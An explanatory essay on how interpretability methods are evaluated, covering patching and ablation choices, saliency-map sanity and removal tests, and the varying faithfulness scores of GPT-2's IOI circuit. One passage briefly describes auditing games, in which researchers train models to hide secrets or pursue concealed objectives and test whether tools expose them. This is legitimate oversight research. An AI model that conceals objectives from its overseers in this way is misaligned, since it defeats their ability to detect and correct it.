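# Inconsistent evaluation in interpretability research and the case for shared benchmarks

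## Interpretability methods and the parts of an evaluation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not write the computation the trained network performs, and they usually cannot determine it by looking at the network. Researchers build methods for recovering parts of that computation. They want to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour, correct faults, predict how a system will act on unfamiliar inputs, and in some cases extract knowledge that a network has acquired but people have not.

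Researchers use many different methods to check whether the resulting explanations are correct. Two groups studying the same network may give it different sentences, intervene on its internal workings differently, and measure success with different metrics, so their scores cannot be compared. Some researchers have responded by building benchmarks, which are published tests that score different methods on the same data with the same metrics.

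*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three strands of work. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Others try to explain why a large network made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability, the youngest strand, studies how a network's internal parts solve a whole class of problems. One common approach is to break the network into components, guess what each one does, and then evaluate the guess by testing it.

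### What the methods produce

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For an image classifier, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels the classification is most sensitive to. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their November 2026 survey of the field, that these maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

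Circuits are an attempt to explain how a model performs a task. Most of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Researchers can draw these components as a graph. A circuit is a part of the graph that researchers say carries out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift.

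Heads and neurons are awkward units to study, though, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network meant to address this problem. It is trained to convert the model's activations at some layer (the list of numbers that the layer passes on) into a longer list that is almost all zeros, and then to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept.

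A steering direction is a pattern of activations that researchers add to a model's internal signals to push its output a certain way. A simple way to compute one is to average the model's activations over texts that show a trait such as rudeness, then subtract the average over texts that do not. SAE features can also serve as steering directions.

Neurons and features come without labels, so researchers write natural-language descriptions of them, or have a language model write them from the texts on which a feature is most active. Some newer tools describe activations directly instead of describing features. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these tools: activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which write free-form descriptions of them.

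Any of these methods becomes an auditing tool when an investigator uses it to find out what a model is hiding. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to keep a secret or pursue a concealed objective. They then check whether an investigator, often an AI agent, uncovers the secret or objective more often with the tool than without it.

### Patching and ablation

Many explanations amount to a causal claim that a particular component matters for a particular answer. Researchers test such claims by interfering with the model while it runs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry the identity of the landmark, but also the information that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. The aim is to find which component handles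 the landmark.

Activation patching tests which components of a model carry a particular piece of information, such as which landmark a sentence mentions. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of one component, for instance one MLP block, with the value saved from the Louvre sentence. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Swapping the output of a component that only deals with English or grammar has no effect, because the two sentences do not differ in those respects. Repeating the swap for every component shows where in the model the landmark matters.

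Ablation is a blunter method that tests what happens when researchers remove a component's information, which they can do in several ways. A(x) denotes the signal that component A produces on sentence x.

- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over many sentences.
- Resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), where x′ is another sentence from the same set, such as "The Louvre is in".

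Zero ablation removes everything the component carried, including information about English and grammar. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the model may never encounter in normal use. Mean and resample ablation are narrower. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods delete what varies across the set of sentences and keep what is constant. If every sentence names a landmark and asks where it is, mean ablation keeps the information that the question is about location but removes the information that the landmark is the Colosseum.

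Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the original information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. After a swap from the Louvre sentence, the rest of the model may behave as if the landmark were the Louvre, or may receive contradictory signals. To separate the two effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that damages the model least. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The best constant can't do more damage than the others, by construction, but the size of the gap is an empirical result, and Li and Janson's analysis attributes most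 of the "importance" measured by the usual ablations to spoofing.

Neither the methods nor their names are settled. Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" and "activation patching" interchangeably, and Heimersheim and Nanda list four other names for patching. The useful distinction between ablation and patching is their purpose. Ablation is meant to remove information, while patching swaps in a chosen alternative to trace its effect.

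Either way, someone has to measure how far the output moved. Before a model picks a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Suppose the difference is +4 on the Colosseum sentence and −4 on the Louvre sentence. A patch that brings it to 0 has moved the model halfway from one answer to the other.

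Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by keeping the circuit intact, ablating everything else, and measuring how much of the original output remains. If nearly all of it remains, they call the circuit faithful.

### The choices behind a score

An evaluation protocol is the full set of choices used to produce a score: the model, the task, the data, the intervention, the metric, the baseline, the averaging method and the random seeds. Changing any of these can change the score.

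The model, task and data determine what an evaluation score measures. Barez and colleagues warn that a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues note that results for models with planted behaviours can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour in. Whether a finding appears at all can depend on the data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify an SAE feature for refusing requests. The feature failed to carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

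Miller and colleagues divide the intervention into six choices, including the size of the units, the replacement value, the word positions affected, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination. Such differences can affect results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to see where it handles facts about landmarks and other subjects. When they garbled the subject of the sentence with random noise, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, the peak was far weaker. Across their variants, the noise method gave a peak two to five times as high.

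The direction of a patch can also change which components look important. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. If researchers patch a wrong signal into a normal run, one component at a time, each of A, B and C breaks the answer, so all three look important. If they instead patch a right signal into a corrupted run, only C restores the answer, since repairing A leaves B broken. Both results are correct. Heimersheim and Nanda use this case to show that the first direction tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient.

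Which effects an experiment detects depends on the metric. A component that adds 2 to the answer's logit always adds 2 to the logit difference, but it may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when the top answer changes. In Zhang and Nanda's test with replaced names, logit difference identified both of the known heads that work against the correct answer, while probability identified only one. However, logit difference also rises when a patch merely reduces the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

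A baseline is the score against which a method's improvement is measured. If an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour correctly 70% of the time with a tool, the tool has helped only if the agent does worse without it. For features, random directions or single neurons can serve as the baseline.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of any single prompt, but a model can compute its answer differently from one prompt to the next, so the average may describe a computation that rarely occurs. When a method involves training, its results can also depend on the random seed. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds as a known failure mode of SAEs, so a feature found in one training run may have no match in another.

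### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can easily score an image classifier by comparing its outputs with labels written by people. Interpretability researchers usually have no such labels, because the true mechanism of a trained network is what they are trying to find. They have ground truth only when they built the network around a known mechanism or trained a known behaviour into it.

Even careful study can fail to establish whether an explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Researchers can be much less sure that they have the right explanation for a large language model than for these small networks, which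 were closely analyzed mathematically.

So researchers fall back on proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the quality of an explanation. The right proxy depends on what the explanation is for. Some methods are meant to predict a model's behaviour, and others to locate its causes or give people an account they can follow. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, calls for making practical use a core criterion and for researchers to name the decisions their findings enable, though it keeps a place for work without immediate use. The metrics differ accordingly. Researchers usually grade SAEs on how well they reconstruct activations and how few features they need, circuits on faithfulness, and steering directions on how much they change behaviour, although all three can be used to steer a model.

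The tool test by Karvonen and colleagues shows how much a tool's usefulness depends on the goal. They collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. In one, Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether each of many such edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs had all helped investigators in auditing games, but in this test none of them helped the agent predict better than it did from reading the conversation alone.

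The two results are compatible. A planted secret tends to appear in the activations as something that didn't come from the prompt, and a tool can flag it. The cause of a natural behaviour is already in the prompt, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their test is also a proxy, since anyone able to run the model could make the edit and observe the result. The test is valuable for similar questions that can't be checked this way.

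### From the demand of 2017 to the complaint of 2026

The call for better evaluation is older than most of the methods above. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation largely relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss the underlying intuitions, but asked how to tell whether a model explained by a few features is more interpretable than one explained by a few typical examples.

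Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three types. Application-grounded tests put real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without an explanation. Human-grounded tests give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and use a formal proxy, such as how few features a model uses. This last type requires the fewest resources, and it includes circuit faithfulness and SAE reconstruction error. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model being tested. Their main rule was that the evaluation should match the claim, so a paper claiming that a method helps doctors should test whether it does. They also wanted shared collections of real tasks, like those that already existed for classification, but expected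 these to be harder to build because people would have to do the assessing.

Three years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) turned from definitions to research practice in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. According to Lee and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos criticised researchers for using heatmaps and similar pictures to build intuition without making claims that a test could refute.

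By November 2026 the field had far more methods and several benchmarks, yet Barez and colleagues describe the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge. They find that papers often report hand-picked examples, leave out failures and underreport reproducibility, and that many omit comparisons with simple alternatives. They also see researchers putting more effort into showing that explanations are understandable than into showing that they are faithful, which rewards explanations that merely persuade. They propose their own framework but leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

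### Inconsistent, noisy and invalid evaluation

These complaints mix three problems that need different evidence and different remedies.

Evaluation is inconsistent when papers use different protocols. Their scores then can't be compared directly, even if each protocol is sound, as with the two directions of patching. Researchers can detect inconsistency by holding the method and model fixed, changing one evaluation choice, and checking whether the conclusion changes. A shared benchmark removes the problem because every paper then uses the same protocol.

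A noisy protocol gives different scores when researchers repeat it with a new random seed or a fresh sample of prompts. Agreeing on the protocol does not remove this variation. If two methods' scores differ by less than this variation, their ranking is unreliable, and only more runs or larger samples can improve it.

An invalid protocol measures the wrong thing, even if its results are consistent. For example, a tool that describes activations in words may give good answers by inferring the original prompt from the activations and then reasoning about the prompt as any reader could. It will score well on every repeat, but its high scores are not evidence that it has explained the model's internal processing. Studies that Barez and colleagues cite found this failure to be common and severe.

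The distinction between noise and invalidity comes from measurement theory, which psychologists and other social scientists developed for concepts they could not observe directly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Researchers can detect random error by repeating a measurement. To detect systematic error, they need something outside the protocol to check it against, such as a network with a known mechanism or a null model, which is a randomised network with nothing to find. A benchmark built on an invalid metric would make papers comparable, but the comparisons would be misleading.

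## Saliency maps: rankings that change with the test

Saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark which pixels or words mattered for a prediction, are the earliest well-documented case of inconsistent evaluation. From 2018 onwards, researchers proposed several tests for comparing the methods that produce these maps. The methods ranked differently depending on the test, and later work traced part of the difference to flaws in the tests.

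Most of the methods in this dispute start from the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the amount by which the score of the predicted class would change if the pixel changed slightly. The other methods modify or replace this calculation:

- Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking maps.
- Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
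- SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.
- GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, so its maps are smooth blobs. Guided GradCAM multiplies such a map by a Guided Backprop map to recover fine detail.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels.

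### The randomisation test

An edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the objects in an image. It involves no neural network, so it can't explain one. Yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them, and proposed a test with a null model:

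1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the network has no learned weights left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If the map barely changes, it can't be showing anything the network learned. In a second test, the researcher shuffles the training labels, trains a network to memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

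Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. They also ran the first test on Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The sign of each pixel's value shows whether the pixel counts for or against a class. When they ignored the signs, the maps before and after randomisation remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply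 gradients by the input, so the shape of the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

Adebayo and colleagues called their work a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but other researchers used the test to select and discard methods. Researchers have since used null models in other kinds of interpretability work.

### Objections to the randomisation test

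If a saliency map is the same for a trained network and a random one, the method may be ignoring the network, or both networks may be responding to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network still responds to the digit's shape, so a correct map would highlight the digit for both networks.

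They therefore built tasks in which the trained and random networks should respond to different things. In one, they pasted together two photographs of objects from different groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. If that object was the espresso, the map should mark it and leave out the baboon. Guided Backprop passed this test because, like the plain gradient, it highlighted only the named object for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

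This shows that Guided Backprop's maps depend on the network for at least some tasks. It is weaker evidence that the method is as good as the gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and did not repeat the test with shuffled labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the randomisation test to text and found that a method's result could differ widely between models and tasks.

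Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the randomisation test on other grounds. They covered the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred patches and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked these two groups in the opposite order.

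They traced the reversal to two properties of the test. The first is the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues had used, among others, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For patches A and B, one of its factors is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is the index. A method that draws random dots therefore gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them in this test for a reason unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

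The second property is the order in which layers are randomised. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same features as before. If they don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network and found that the output scores often stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A map that changed completely would have been inaccurate, because much of the network's behaviour was preserved.

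Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should depend on the network. They would use the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. Five of the six had co-written the paper that introduced LRP, one of the methods they defend, but their argument about noise does not depend on LRP, and anyone can check it from the formula.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as expected from the noise argument. But the largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second version drops the similarity measure. It randomises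 the whole network and checks whether the map's entropy, a measure of disorder, has increased. This version ranked Guided Backprop above the gradient.

The repairs did not produce a stable ranking. No method led on all the datasets and networks, and a map of random values sometimes narrowly beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests from 0 to 1, according to whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of task and methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. It was never the best of the three, but neither repaired version scored above 0.74.

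### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Removal tests are more direct. A researcher deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, usually by painting them a uniform colour, and measures how far the classifier's accuracy drops. If the map is right, accuracy should drop sharply.

A photograph with a large part painted grey is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's accuracy may fall because it has lost the important pixels, or because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the second effect by deleting 90% of pixels at random. The accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way scored 63.53%, which shows that most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

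Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds on this result. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

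They then applied ROAR to 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and mostly did worse. Plain SmoothGrad did not beat the random choice either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. The best version still depended on the dataset. It used the gradient as its base on ImageNet and photographs of food, but Guided Backprop on photographs of birds.

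Squaring a map moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top. This change alone raised the three basic methods from below the random baseline to slightly above it. When Hooker and colleagues reversed the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, the methods' scores hardly differed.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The map explains the original network, but accuracy is measured on a new one, which may rely on pixels that the original ignored. If two regions carry the same information, deleting one of them won't make the new network less accurate, even if the original depended on it entirely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both problems, but argued that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence for a map and that testing several deletion levels would reveal redundant features.

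### Removal order and the shape of the mask

A removal test can delete the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a good map, accuracy falls fast in the first case and stays high in the second. The two orders can favour different methods, even for an image with only four pixels. Suppose pixels a, b, c and d contribute 5, 3, 1 and 0 to a class score of 9. Two methods rank them as follows.

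| Method | Ranking, most important first | Score after deleting the top pixel | Score after deleting the bottom pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a, c, d, b | 4 | 6 |
| Y | b, a, c, d | 6 | 9 |

Method X wins when the test removes the top-ranked pixel, because X ranked the most important pixel first, but method Y wins when the test removes the bottom-ranked pixel, because X wrongly ranked b last. The result also depends on how many pixels the test removes. If it removes the top two, the score falls to 3 for X and to 1 for Y, so Y wins in both orders.

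In this example, each order gives correct information about a different part of the ranking. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a second source of conflict, which is an artefact. Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the test paints over it. The retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the painted patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

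Rong and colleagues expressed the information about the class that remains in an edited image as the information in the surviving pixel values, plus the information in the shape of the deleted area (the mask), minus a correction. The correction is zero when the network can tell exactly which pixels are missing, as it can when they are all filled with a colour used for nothing else. The class information leaked by the mask then counts in full. It raises accuracy whether the most or the least important pixels are deleted first, which harms a method's score in the first case and improves it in the second.

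Their own benchmark, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), hides the mask by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels. They found that this made the ranking of Integrated Gradients and two smoothed variants of it more consistent between the two orders. It also made retraining unnecessary, which reduced computation by up to 99%.

ROAD did not remove every effect of the mask's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network scored 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird.

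This suggested a way to raise a method's score without improving the method. Song and colleagues blurred finished saliency maps, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, since it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A different smoothing filter did almost as well. These counts show how often scores improved, but not by how much. The change was sometimes small, and blurring had no clear effect on the scores of GradCAM, whose maps are already smooth.

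They also proved that a worse explanation can get a better score. Suppose each image has two pixels and the first alone determines the label. Half of the models being explained rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and a perfect method highlights the pixel each model relies on. A fixed map that always highlights the first pixel does not depend on the model at all, but it gets a better ROAR score because the test then always deletes the informative pixel.

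An earlier experiment also suggests that smoothing improves ROAR scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a method that scored slightly below GradCAM on ROAR and matched it once its maps were smoothed. This bias may also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to delete whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels. Noise therefore improves a map's score in the original randomisation test, while blur improves it in ROAR. A researcher could favour either the gradient or smoother maps through the choice of test, without doing anything improper.

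### Disagreement among methods in practice

People who use attribution methods at work face the same problem and have no benchmark to consult. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and counted against it according to another.

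The interviewees did not compare the raw importance values, which have different meanings in different methods. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations. Suppose two methods explain a loan refusal, and k is 3:

- Method 1 lists debt (+), salary (−) and age (+).
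- Method 2 lists salary (−), debt (+) and credit history (+).

The extent of the disagreement also depends on the metric. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two lists have in common, here 2/3. Sign agreement also requires the same sign, and is again 2/3. Rank agreement requires the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. Both are 0 here. The other two measures cover a set of features that the user picks. One is the correlation between the two rankings of that set, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

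Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six attribution methods, four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed across types of model and data. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Both samples are small, but they suggest that research had not given practitioners a usable way to choose.

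*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that different methods agree about it. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but agreement is not evidence of correctness, because two methods can share a flaw. The measures of Krishna and colleagues would not reveal a shared flaw because they include no ground truth.

### Toolkits and recent comparisons

Software toolkits removed some of the variation between studies. Quantus, a library from Hedström and collaborators, supplies common code for many tests of attribution methods, including both repaired randomisation tests. This removes differences caused by each group writing its own version of a metric. Users still have to choose the model, the data, the tests and the settings, such as the number of noisy copies to average or the number of bins for the entropy. OpenXAI, a 2022 toolkit, supplied datasets,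 trained models and public leaderboards along with the metrics, but its users still had to decide which metric mattered for their purpose. In 2025, Afful introduced another toolkit in *ExplainBench* and still described the lack of standard evaluation as an open gap.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture, within limits. Fan, Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on hospital records to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. On each of the nine pairs of model and task, they compared attribution methods with each other and with random highlighting. Their score combines both removal orders. It rises when deleting the top-ranked features lowers the model's confidence, and falls when deleting the low-ranked ones does.

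Integrated Gradients beat the random baseline in all nine pairs, and so did SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of features. Integrated Gradients also beat SHAP in seven of the nine. A method that weights a network's attention by its gradients beat Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons, but it works only on networks with attention. Other methods sometimes did worse than random highlighting. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input through the layers, did so in three pairs, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. GIM, a recent gradient method designed for language models, did so in two.

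The top of this ranking is fairly stable across tasks and models, but Fan and colleagues used the same scoring rule throughout, so their study can't show whether the ranking would hold under a different one. They also deleted features without retraining, so Hooker and colleagues' objection still applies: part of each drop in confidence may occur because the edited record is unlike the data the model was trained on. Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on photographs under ROAR but beat chance every time on hospital records. The two studies used different data, networks and removal procedures, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the difference in results.

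## The indirect object identification circuit: one circuit, many faithfulness scores

Researchers have studied the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small more than any other circuit in a language model. The group that found it reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed, varied how they ablated the rest of the model, and got scores from below 0% to well above 100%.

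### The task and the circuit

An indirect object identification (IOI) sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

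One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that appear to do roughly this. Three groups of heads correspond to the three steps:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on the position of the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use that signal to stop the next group from reading "John".
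- Name mover heads read the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Of the other four groups, two help detect the repetition and one lowers the score of the correct name. The last group, the backup name movers, normally does little. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the circuit by mean-ablating every attention head outside it and leaving the MLP blocks intact. The averages came from "ABC" sentences, which use the same templates but contain three different names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but contain no sign of a repeated name. With those heads ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

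Wang and colleagues did not think this score was enough, because a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model. They added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Removing random sets of heads caused little divergence, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by 3.09. The full model was evidently using parts that the circuit lacked.

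Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation without ablation. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the general account whatever the faithfulness score.

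### Six choices in every ablation

The six choices that Miller and colleagues distinguish are:

- **Granularity** is the size of the units, which can be layers, heads, neurons or SAE features.
- **Component** is what the researcher replaces. Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later part of the model that reads it. Ablating an edge changes it for only one of those readers. A path is a whole chain of edges.
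- **Value** is the replacement signal, such as zero, a mean or a resampled activation.
- **Token positions** are the words at which the ablation applies. It can apply at every word or follow the positions given in the circuit's description.
- **Direction** is whether the researcher starts from a normal sentence and removes the signal, or starts from a corrupted sentence and restores it.
- **Set** is whether the researcher changes the circuit itself or everything outside it.

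The seven papers they compared studied gender bias, factual recall, IOI, automated circuit discovery, Python documentation ("docstrings"), choosing a later year ("greater-than") and naming an athlete's sport. This table shows how each paper evaluated its circuits or components.

| Subject | Units | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Restore | Circuit |
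| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Resample | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node | Mean | Specific | Remove | Outside |
| Automated discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample | All | Remove | Outside |
| Docstrings | Heads | Node | Resample | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | All | Remove | Outside |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | Specific | Remove | Outside |

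Some of these differences can affect the score even though they look harmless. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and ablating everything else in a normal run both test whether the circuit can produce the answer. But a restored signal can also travel through the rest of the model, so the score may include computation done outside the circuit. Ablating everything else blocks those routes.

### The IOI circuit under other ablations

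Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges between heads but tested it by ablating nodes, so their test left some edges working that the circuit does not include, such as the edges to the name movers from the heads that read the previous word. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the average score rose from 87% to nearly 150%. A perfect copy of the model would score 100%, so the higher score is a worse result. It means that the circuit as described separates the two names much more strongly than GPT-2 does.

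Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Ablating at every word position instead of the positions in the circuit's description also lowered the score.

The circuit for athletes' sports helps explain why mean and resample ablation give different results. The model chooses among three sports, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Miller and colleagues got about 33% when they replaced all of the model's activations with means. They got 0% with resampled activations, because these came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. Li and Janson call this kind of false information spoofing.

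The IOI score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more ABC sentences. They reproduced the published 87% with only about four. They suspect that the original code divided the requested number of sentences among the templates, leaving few for each. A mean over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which may push the model towards wrong answers. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first.

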